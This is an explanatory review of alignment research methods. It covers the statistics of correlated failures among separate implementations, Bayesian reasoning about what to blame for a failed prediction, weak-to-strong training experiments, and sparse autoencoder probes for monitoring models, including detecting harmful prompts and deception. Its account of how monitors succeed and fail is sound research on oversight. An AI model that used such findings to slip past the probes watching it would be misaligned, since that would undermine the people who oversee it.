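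P(both fail) = (mean of q)² + variance of q

Suppose two implementations are equally likely to fail on any given input, and fail independently on it. The probability that both fail on a random input is then the square of their average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. If one failure didn't make the other more likely, the probability would be only the square. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. For example, suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, because tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely.

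The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. Instead they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because the failures cluster on a few difficult inputs. Once one program has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

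Eckhardt and Lee also studied larger groups, using assumed distributions of difficulty because nobody had measured the real ones. In one case, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote needed 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion runs, though five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. In another case, some inputs caused at least half the programs to fail, and no number of versions could bring the failure rate below five in a million, a floor that corresponds to the limit of 0.231.

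The formula applies to alignment if we replace inputs with sound ideas, since some ideas are harder to build than others. A shared flaw is the extreme case, in which every attempt fails. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.4, there is a 0.3 probability that all attempts at a sound idea will fail, and otherwise each attempt fails with probability 0.6. The mean chance of failure is 0.72 and its variance is about 0.034, so two attempts both fail with probability 0.72² + 0.034, or 0.552. The earlier formula gives the same number.

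This means that failures can be correlated even when no benchmark is broken and no team has made a mistake. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The average is still 0.4, but five failures now leave belief in the idea at 0.23 instead of 0.07, because they suggest that the idea, if sound, is hard to get working. A list of what the attempts share won't reveal this kind of dependence.

Deliberately different methods can weaken it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop in different ways. If q_A and q_B are the chances of failure under methods A and B, then

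P(both fail) = (mean of q_A) × (mean of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is small if the inputs that are hard for A are not especially hard for B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the coin example, if one coin lands tails with probability 0.4 and then 0.6, and the other with probability 0.6 and then 0.4, both land tails with probability 0.24. It is doubtful whether this ever happens in real projects. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the Knight and Leveson data showed a positive correlation, and a negative one came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors.

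The theory also implies that when one working version is enough, it is better to split five versions among three equally good methods as two, two and one than as three, one and one. But a different method can be so much worse that it loses this advantage. In the example with a shared flaw, a sixth failure in the old setup multiplies the odds by 0.94. A failed attempt that avoids the flaw but had only a 5% chance of success multiplies them by 0.95, so it counts slightly less against the idea than another failure in the suspect setup.

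### Dividing the blame

Philosophers have applied the same theorem to Duhem's problem of what to blame for a failed prediction. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) discusses a case from astronomy. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for a gradual speeding-up of the Moon, but Adams later found a mistake in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. The prediction also depended on the auxiliary assumption that influences on the Earth's rotation, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was 0.897 and the auxiliary assumption's was about 0.003.

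Newton's theory lost little probability because its serious rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling estimated that theories able to explain it made up only 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to all the rivals. The result did not depend on the theory starting out more probable than the auxiliary assumption. When Dorling gave the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, they ended at 0.56 and 0.07.

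An alignment idea lacks this protection, because failure is very likely if the idea is unsound. Suppose the idea has a 0.9 probability of being sound, the auxiliary assumptions have a 0.6 probability of all holding, and a sound idea succeeds whenever they hold. One failure then lowers the probability of the idea to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary assumptions to 0.13. The auxiliary assumptions still lose more probability than the idea, but the idea loses far more than Newton's theory did. Dorling drew a similar contrast with the social sciences, where he thought plausible rival theories usually predict the result that counts against a theory.

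The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed in 2001 that a Bayesian should isolate this part of the evidence, which is the effect of learning only that the hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions are not all true. On this approach, a failure counts more against the idea when we are more confident in the auxiliary assumptions. If their probability starts at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same failure lowers the idea's probability from 0.9 to 0.47. A team that has checked its code, tuning and benchmark beforehand can therefore learn much more from a single failure.

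The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach because a Bayesian reconstruction does not show which hypothesis is to blame. Her objection is serious for anyone who treats the output as a verdict, since a team attached to its idea can always get a high probability by choosing a low p and a high s. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Neptune turned out to be there. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Gershman (2019) recounts that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan before general relativity explained the anomaly without it. Le Verrier could not have used a formula to determine which planet was real. But researchers can use the calculation to identify the disagreements that matter most, such as whether s is 0.05 or 0.5, so that they know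 what to investigate.

### Does varied evidence always count for more?

In the model, a failure by an implementation without the shared flaw counts more against the idea than another failure by one that has it. This is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis has exceptions.

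Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found cases in which a hypothesis gains more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. They assumed that an unreliable instrument gives random results. If one instrument keeps giving the same result, it probably isn't random, so repetition is evidence that the instrument works. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumed instead that an unreliable source is biased in the same direction every time. This largely restored the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger support. Alignment experiments can be unreliable in either way. Training that gives very different results with different random seeds behaves somewhat like a random instrument, and repeated runs can expose it. A benchmark with wrong labels is biased, and rerunning it will only reproduce the error.

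Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the assumption of systematic bias and distinguished two kinds of variety. Sources can have separate reasons for being unreliable, and they can test different consequences of the hypothesis. Sources with fully separate reasons for being unreliable always gave stronger support than sources with fully shared ones. Testing different consequences did not always help, even when the sources were probably reliable.

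Their formulas show how this can happen. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and each of its consequences holds 30% of the time if it is true and 3% of the time if it is false. A source with a 90% chance of being reliable reports on them, and if it is unreliable, it is equally likely to be biased towards yes or no. Two positive reports on the same consequence raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.81, but positive reports on two different consequences raise it only to 0.72. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences seldom hold, so two positive reports suggest that the source is biased.

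Joint failures are different because a version is likely to fail whether or not the idea is sound. Here the hypothesis is that an idea is unsound, and the consequence is that a particular version fails a fair test. With the earlier numbers, the probability of failure is 95% if the idea is unsound and 60% if it is sound. In these comparisons, different consequences can give weaker support than a single one only when the two probabilities add up to less than one, and here they add up to 1.55. Under these assumptions, failures on different tests therefore count more against the idea than the same number of failures on one test.

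Philosophers still disagree about cases where sources are partly independent. Landes (2021) argued in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's counterexamples disappear with a better measure of partial independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable instrument is completely uninformative in the models on both sides, and proposes a different model. That model seems closer to the situation in alignment, since a mediocre benchmark usually still measures something.

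In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compared repeated and varied measurements with ways of becoming more confident in the instrument itself, such as calibrating it. Calibration resembles a positive control and is often more practical when a new test would be expensive.

Jonah Schupbach, another philosopher of science, offers a more usable account of variety, in which a new result strengthens earlier ones if it can rule out a rival explanation that they left open. The kind of variety that matters depends on which rival explanations are plausible. Running an experiment on a different brand of processor adds almost nothing unless someone suspects that the hardware affected the result. If two steering methods lose to prompting on AxBench, one rival explanation is that AxBench favours prompting. Scoring a third method on AxBench cannot rule that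 out, however original the method is, but retesting the first two on a different, well-checked measure can.

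## What have separate implementations of weak-to-strong training shown?

Weak-to-strong training is used to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the advanced system. The idea is that the larger model can learn a task from the smaller one's labels without copying all the mistakes in them. The larger model may already have most of the abilities the task requires, so the labels may only have to show it which task to do.

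Several teams have tested weak-to-strong training, with some reporting that it works reliably and others that it fails. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three claims: that the larger model usually outperforms its supervisor, that certain additions improve the method, and that the method would still work with human supervisors. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

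### How the method works

An experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, or what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision.

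Most teams report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise DINO, a much stronger vision model. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's accuracy was 54.90%, the student's was 66.83% and the ceiling was 74.49%. The student therefore closed 11.93 of the 19.59 percentage points between its supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 61%. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

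The performance gap recovered (PGR) is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In one of Jeon's experiments with Amazon reviews, that gap was only 1.6 points. A gain of half a point gave a PGR of 31%, and a rival method that lost about three and a half points had a PGR of −218%.

### One team, three different results

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method at OpenAI. The experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict text, from the family of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

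On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, and PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess.

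If one team had tried only the language tasks and another only reward modelling, they could have published opposite conclusions about the same idea. Reward modelling, which gave the poor result, was also the task closest to alignment practice, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. The data for that experiment were proprietary, so outside researchers could not rerun it.

OpenAI released a reimplementation of part of the work, which focuses on tasks with two possible answers and includes a vision experiment with AlexNet and DINO. SourceForge's *Weak-to-Strong*, a page for a copy of the code, describes the reimplementation's results as qualitatively similar to the paper's. This gives some support to the language results but provides no evidence about reward modelling.

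### EleutherAI's implementation

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. It used OpenAI's 22 datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets, meaning the student beat its supervisor. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, so there was almost no gap to recover.

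The two teams' attempts were not fully independent. EleutherAI used mostly the same datasets as OpenAI and based its code partly on OpenAI's release, so a fault in either could have affected both results. OpenAI's supervisors and students shared an architecture and training text, which might explain the effect by making the labels unusually easy to learn from. EleutherAI's new experiment weakened this explanation by finding the effect with Qwen and Llama, which come from different companies. EleutherAI also measured how well a model ranked positive examples above negative ones, instead of accuracy, so the effect does not depend on OpenAI's choice of score.

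EleutherAI's standard training also departed from the plain method by including an extra term that OpenAI had proposed as an improvement. The term made little difference in EleutherAI's comparison, and Jeon's team got positive PGRs with the plain method on ordinary Amazon reviews.

### Students that got worse

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and their supervisors were smaller models such as Falcon-7B. In one experiment, the supervisors answered questions in the voice of a pirate and sometimes got the facts wrong. The students picked up the voice, but their answers became much less accurate than before training. Training on weaker models' answers also often made GPT-3.5-Turbo substantially worse at mathematics problems.

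This doesn't contradict a positive PGR, because the two teams used different baselines. OpenAI compared the student with its supervisor, whereas Somerstep and colleagues compared it with the same model before any weak training. They argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student beats that model. If weak training lowers a student's performance halfway to its supervisor's level, the student fails this test but still has a positive PGR.

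In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, which averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions, to supervise a 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The PGR is 83%, but the weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement over the larger model's starting score that correct labels did.

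Students can pass the stricter test. In that experiment, students given plain weak-to-strong training outperformed their untrained versions in all eight pairings of supervisor and student. But two of the pairings used the same model in both roles, and those students also gained about six points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the question format rather than from knowledge a stronger student already had.

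The choice of student probably explains some of the remaining difference. Base models have a lot to gain from almost any training on a task. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were already extensively trained as assistants, so poor examples could do more harm.

Somerstep's team also proved, for a simplified regression model, that training on biased weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The student's final bias is a compromise between the supervisor's bias and its own initial bias. However, the remaining error can be smaller than the supervisor's, so the proof does not rule out a student that outperforms its supervisor.

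### When the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground

In the OpenAI and EleutherAI experiments, the supervisor labelled examples from the same dataset it had learned from. Jeon and colleagues instead trained their supervisor, AlexNet, on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. The student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

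The paper's abstract describes this as a failure of the plain method under distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of data. The shift clearly hurt in the image experiments, but it did not make the method fail everywhere. On three further image datasets, the student gained slightly on two and lost slightly on one. PGR was positive in all five text comparisons, ranging from 11% to 50%, and was 22% and 41% in two tests on preferences.

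*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a more specific kind of mismatch. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps in most cases but has nothing to do with the right answer. For instance, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. The few cows in deserts then form a minority group on which the model does badly.

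Let l be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, u its share of the data the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test data. In the simplest case of Liu's linear model, where the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels, the student's advantage over its supervisor is proportional to

k + S[(t − l)² − (u − l)²]

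Here k is the number of dimensions in which the supervisor represents the background, and S measures how distinct the two groups are. When u equals l, the expression is always positive and the student outperforms the supervisor. If the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the student does worse than the supervisor whenever S is greater than 12.5k.

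Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the main prediction. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, students gained on data with the same imbalance. They gained less as their own data became more balanced, because it no longer matched what the supervisor had seen, even though balanced data would normally be an improvement.

These failures show a limit of the original finding but do not contradict it. OpenAI and EleutherAI had kept the two sets of data similar, so their experiments could not have revealed the problem.

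### Which errors does the student inherit?

Other theoretical work asks why a student should ever beat the model it learns to imitate. The usual answer is that it fails to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a simple kind of linear student, measuring error as average squared error:

student's gain = the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot reproduce − the error the student would make even with correct labels

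The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can reproduce the supervisors' largest errors.

The number of weak labels also matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a linear supervisor and student with the same capacity and training rule. They found that the student can still outperform the supervisor, but only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the supervisor's noise. When they gave the student greater capacity, they also found conditions in which extra labels only helped.

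Burns and colleagues had seen something similar in practice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. A team that trains for too long can therefore get a negative result from a version that would have worked if they had stopped earlier. But finding the best time to stop requires correct labels, which people don't have in the cases the method is meant for.

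The theories suggest that the mixed results reflect a single effect that depends on several conditions. They deserve only moderate weight because they describe linear models and appeared after the first experiments, and because someone with enough theories to choose from can explain almost any pattern of success and failure. Liu's prediction about matching data is the most convincing because the team tested it on real images. None of this work establishes why reward modelling went so badly at OpenAI. Jeon's higher PGRs on preference tasks suggest that 10% is not typical of all such tasks, but Jeon's team used different data and a different score.

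### Attempts to improve the method

OpenAI's most successful addition was the confidence term, which rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With EleutherAI's settings, this amounts to rounding the student's current answer to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) and training on the average of that number and the weak label. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to yes, the target is (0.3 + 1)/2, or 0.65.

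When OpenAI paired its smallest supervisor with its largest student, the auxiliary confidence loss term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term was slightly harmful for smaller students. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the research, says the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

EleutherAI got better results with the term on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. The team called the evidence weak because a t-test gave p = 0.135 and a rank-based Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.079. A simpler test that counts only wins and losses would give p = 0.013, presumably because the five losses were large compared with many of the wins. As in the many-analyst studies, the conclusion depends on which reasonable test is used, and here it also depends on whether one cares about the typical dataset or the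 average gain.

EleutherAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's, because the confidence term also had little effect in the part of OpenAI's results where EleutherAI estimated its own models would fall. If computing power grows with the square of a model's size, as the team assumed, its student had about 256 times as much as its supervisor, while OpenAI's large gain came from a gap of about ten million times. Jeon's results are more discouraging, because the confidence term gave a lower PGR than the plain method in six of seven text comparisons. One of those used a 70-billion-parameter student, but its supervisor answered only 25.7% of the medical questions correctly, so the student had little to learn from. Somerstep's team could not change the training objective of OpenAI's models, so it mixed the student's own answers into the data. That made the answers more accurate but weakened the pirate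 voice, and it is weak evidence about the original term.

EleutherAI's other additions mostly failed:

- The team had the trained student relabel the data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
- Two other changes to the training objective were not convincingly better than the plain version.
- Simple classifiers, trained on the student's internal activations and the weak labels, did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets. This was true whether the team used them to make predictions, to relabel the data or to remove suspicious examples.

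The team warned that these negative results may not hold for larger models, and the history of the confidence term shows why. They also suggested that plain training might already draw out nearly everything the student model knew about these tasks.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues later had much more success removing suspicious examples. They trained a small network to judge from the supervisor's activations whether a label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most highly. The 13-billion-parameter student trained on these labels scored 80.9%, compared with 74.7% when trained on unfiltered weak labels and 81.2% when trained on correct ones. Filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of correct labels in five of the eight pairings, and better results in one.

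This network learned from correct labels on a related dataset, while EleutherAI's classifiers had only weak ones. It also worked less well when the researchers moved it to a task with a different answer format. EleutherAI's failure is therefore evidence against filtering with weak labels alone, not against filtering in general. Li and Cai give a theoretical reason why weak labels alone can fall short. They constructed two situations that no one can tell apart without correct labels, although learning from the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other.

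Somerstep and colleagues proposed showing the student some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, having it write better labels, and then training it on those. This largely preserved accuracy in the pirate experiment. In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved that under their assumptions this approach also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Researchers are still looking for improvements, partly with AI agents, as in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

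### Would it work with human supervisors?

In all of these experiments, a model supplied the weak labels. Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways this could make the results too optimistic. First, the student's training text may have included similar tasks with good human answers, whereas nobody can write examples of abilities that no human has. Second, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than those of a small model.

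DINO learned from images without category labels, yet it outperformed AlexNet in both OpenAI's and Jeon's experiments. A student evidently doesn't need to have seen the answers beforehand. But people can label photographs well, so this task is still far from one that is beyond human ability.

OpenAI's experiments also give indirect evidence about whether students imitate their supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, which is encouraging. But when the researchers varied the kind of error, students generalised better from errors that were hard to imitate, so the trend might not continue if human errors are easy to imitate. Repeating the experiment with another pair of models would not resolve this, because the supervisor's errors would still come from a model rather than a human.

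These experiments all use models in place of human supervisors, which could make a method succeed when it would fail with humans, so a failure should count for more than a success. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an experiment using only models succeeds 95% of the time if the method would also work with human supervisors, and 80% of the time if it would not. One success then raises a 50% belief that the method would work with humans to only 54%, while one failure lowers it to 20%. EleutherAI's positive results on 21 datasets add little beyond a single success, since using models would make them all easier for the same reason.

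On this reasoning, the failures under mismatched data matter more for human supervision than the many positive PGRs. People supervising an advanced system would often face problems unlike those they had learned from, like Jeon's radiologist, who might misread scans from an unfamiliar machine. But small students may fail where large ones would succeed, as OpenAI's results with the confidence term suggest.

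The baseline changes too, because someone who already has a capable model wants to know whether human labels would improve it. Somerstep's comparison with the untrained student is more useful for this than PGR. To study human error more directly, Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds label the data for a strong model. Adults could supply the correct answers, so researchers could check whether the student had learned the task or the children's mistakes.

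## What did different teams find when they put sparse autoencoders to use?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's internal activations into simpler parts. These parts are meant to correspond to concepts the model uses, so that researchers can read, monitor and control the model through them. Whether they do is hard to test directly, because nobody has a correct list of a model's concepts to compare them with. Several teams have instead tested whether SAEs do some practical job better than simpler methods. Most chose text classification, and their results differ.

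### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token of text (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, and a single number may be high for several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than there are numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and these patterns overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover these patterns without labels.

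It is a small network with two parts. The *encoder* takes an activation x and works out how strongly each entry in a large learned dictionary is present. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries in those proportions. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*,

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here z lists the strengths, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and σ sets weak strengths to zero. The network learns the W's and b's. Each row of W_dec is one dictionary entry, usually called a feature. In a small example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), activations have 768 numbers and the dictionary has 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once.

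Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each active feature. Suppose an activation is (4, 3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two features together reconstruct the activation exactly, with strengths 4 and 3, for a penalty of 2λ. The third reconstructs it exactly on its own, with strength 5, for a penalty of λ. The penalty can therefore favour one feature for a common combination over separate features for its parts, which is one reason an SAE's features may not match the concepts a researcher has in mind.

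After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. In September and October 2023, a team led by Hoagy Cunningham and a team at Anthropic each reported that SAEs found interpretable features in language models. Their early SAEs penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, which also made the strengths too low. Later variants change how the SAE chooses its active features or how it organises them:

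- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged and the others become zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to rebuild the activation by itself. This reduces absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that an "animal" feature might stay silent on the word "dog" because a "dog" feature already covers it.

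### Classifying text from features

The main alternative to SAEs in classification is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's raw activations for labelled examples. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier trained on feature strengths, often only those of the few features that differ most between the two classes. Because an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, researchers expected SAE probes to do worse when good training data was plentiful. They hoped SAE probes would do better in harder conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

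Any such classifier has to label the whole prompt, but a prompt of 100 tokens produces 100 activations. One option is to use only the activation at the last token, which can contain information from all the tokens before it. Another is *max-pooling*, which records the highest strength each feature reached anywhere in the prompt.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to detect prompts seeking dangerous biological information. The team used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the sparse autoencoders on extra biology text. With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on machine-written prompts. For Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The team described the results as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

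*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested the same use on 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The team imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance.

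The team also tested SAE probes in harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, with one class as rare as 5%, and with up to half of the examples mislabeled. The probes won on some datasets but brought no average gain in any of these conditions. Kantamneni and Engels later wrote, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they had wanted SAEs to win and that promising results kept disappearing when they improved the baselines. On some very noisy datasets, the SAE's apparent advantage came from choosing the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score instead, as a practitioner would have to, they could not reliably tell which method was better.

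Newer designs made little difference either. The team compared eight SAE designs, from the 2023 original to Matryoshka, on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's results were more favourable. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a TopK SAE with about half a million features on GPT-4o, then adapted it to conversations. They tested it on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and film review sentiment. Max-pooled SAE probes outperformed last-token linear probes on everything except sentiment, where they did worse when training data was scarce.

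The best method overall in that study used no SAE. It added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and ran a linear probe on the question's last token. This worked especially well with few training examples, but the model has to process the text again with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommended SAE probes when computing power is limited during use but available beforehand. Training the SAE took 136 billion tokens of text, plus 7.7 billion tokens of conversation.

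### When the test data is unfamiliar

Monitoring a deployed model means classifying text that differs from the training examples, and researchers had most hoped that SAEs would help with this. Most of these studies measure performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

Kantamneni's team tried eight datasets with altered test examples and found that ordinary linear probes usually held up better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the prompts into French. The feature had a clear meaning, but one too narrow for the task, since it was not active on the French phrase at all.

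In work reported in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on other collections, some with disguises absent from the training data. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe using one SAE feature did not fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

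The team suspected that the SAEs were at fault, since Gemma Scope's had not been trained on the chat model's own conversations. Retraining them on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data brought no clear further gain. The team also trained a linear probe on the activations the SAEs reconstructed, which allowed it to use every feature. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the reconstruction had evidently lost some of the relevant information. Retraining the SAEs reduced the gap on unfamiliar data only to 0.039.

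DeepMind's comparison put SAEs at one disadvantage, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental patterns in the training data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But linear probes also outperformed SAE probes when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested both at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Other results on unfamiliar data are more mixed. When Anthropic's team translated its prompts into other languages or re-encoded them, the feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw one 0.90. At OpenAI, SAE probes trained on English text generalised worse to other languages than plain linear probes did, but the gap was smaller when the shift was from single messages to longer conversations.

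The clearest success for SAEs was commercial. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by the Japanese company Rakuten, so that they can be filtered out. For privacy reasons, the classifiers were trained only on invented messages, but they had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token separately. SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any other kind of probe tested, and Rakuten put them into use.

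Goodfire was surprised by this and offered several explanations. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. The task was to label tokens, whereas the earlier studies mostly classified whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, and in a separate comparison, SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes on English alone. The dictionary was eight times as large as the activations, compared with about 32 times in most earlier work, and a bigger dictionary may split one concept among many narrow features.

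Evidence about dictionary size is limited. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that a dictionary of about 262,000 features detected spam less well than one of 16,384. But the larger SAE also had fewer active features per token, and Kantamneni's team had found that the number of active features matters more than dictionary size. Goodfire also compared the probes while varying the share of wrong labels, the amount of training data and how much the data changed, but it left explaining its result to future research.

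DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire preferred probes because they make it easy to add new categories later. The result supports SAE probes over other probes on this task, but not over every other method.

| Study | Model | Dictionary | Task | Pooling | Baseline | Result for SAE probes |
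|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 18-layer model; Claude 3 Sonnet | Extra biology text; 1 million features for Sonnet | Dangerous biology prompts | Last token; maximum | Probe on raw activations | Similar; better on translated and encoded prompts |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B; Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU, 16,000 to 1 million features; TopK for Llama | 113 yes-or-no tasks | Last token; maximum on 60 tasks | Best of five methods; attention probe | No consistent gain |
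| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | JumpReLU, retrained on chat | Harmful intent | Maximum; end of user's message | Linear probe | Worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | TopK, about 512,000 features | Harassment, violence, false answers, sentiment | Maximum; last token | Linear probe, with and without an added question | Better than a plain probe except on sentiment |
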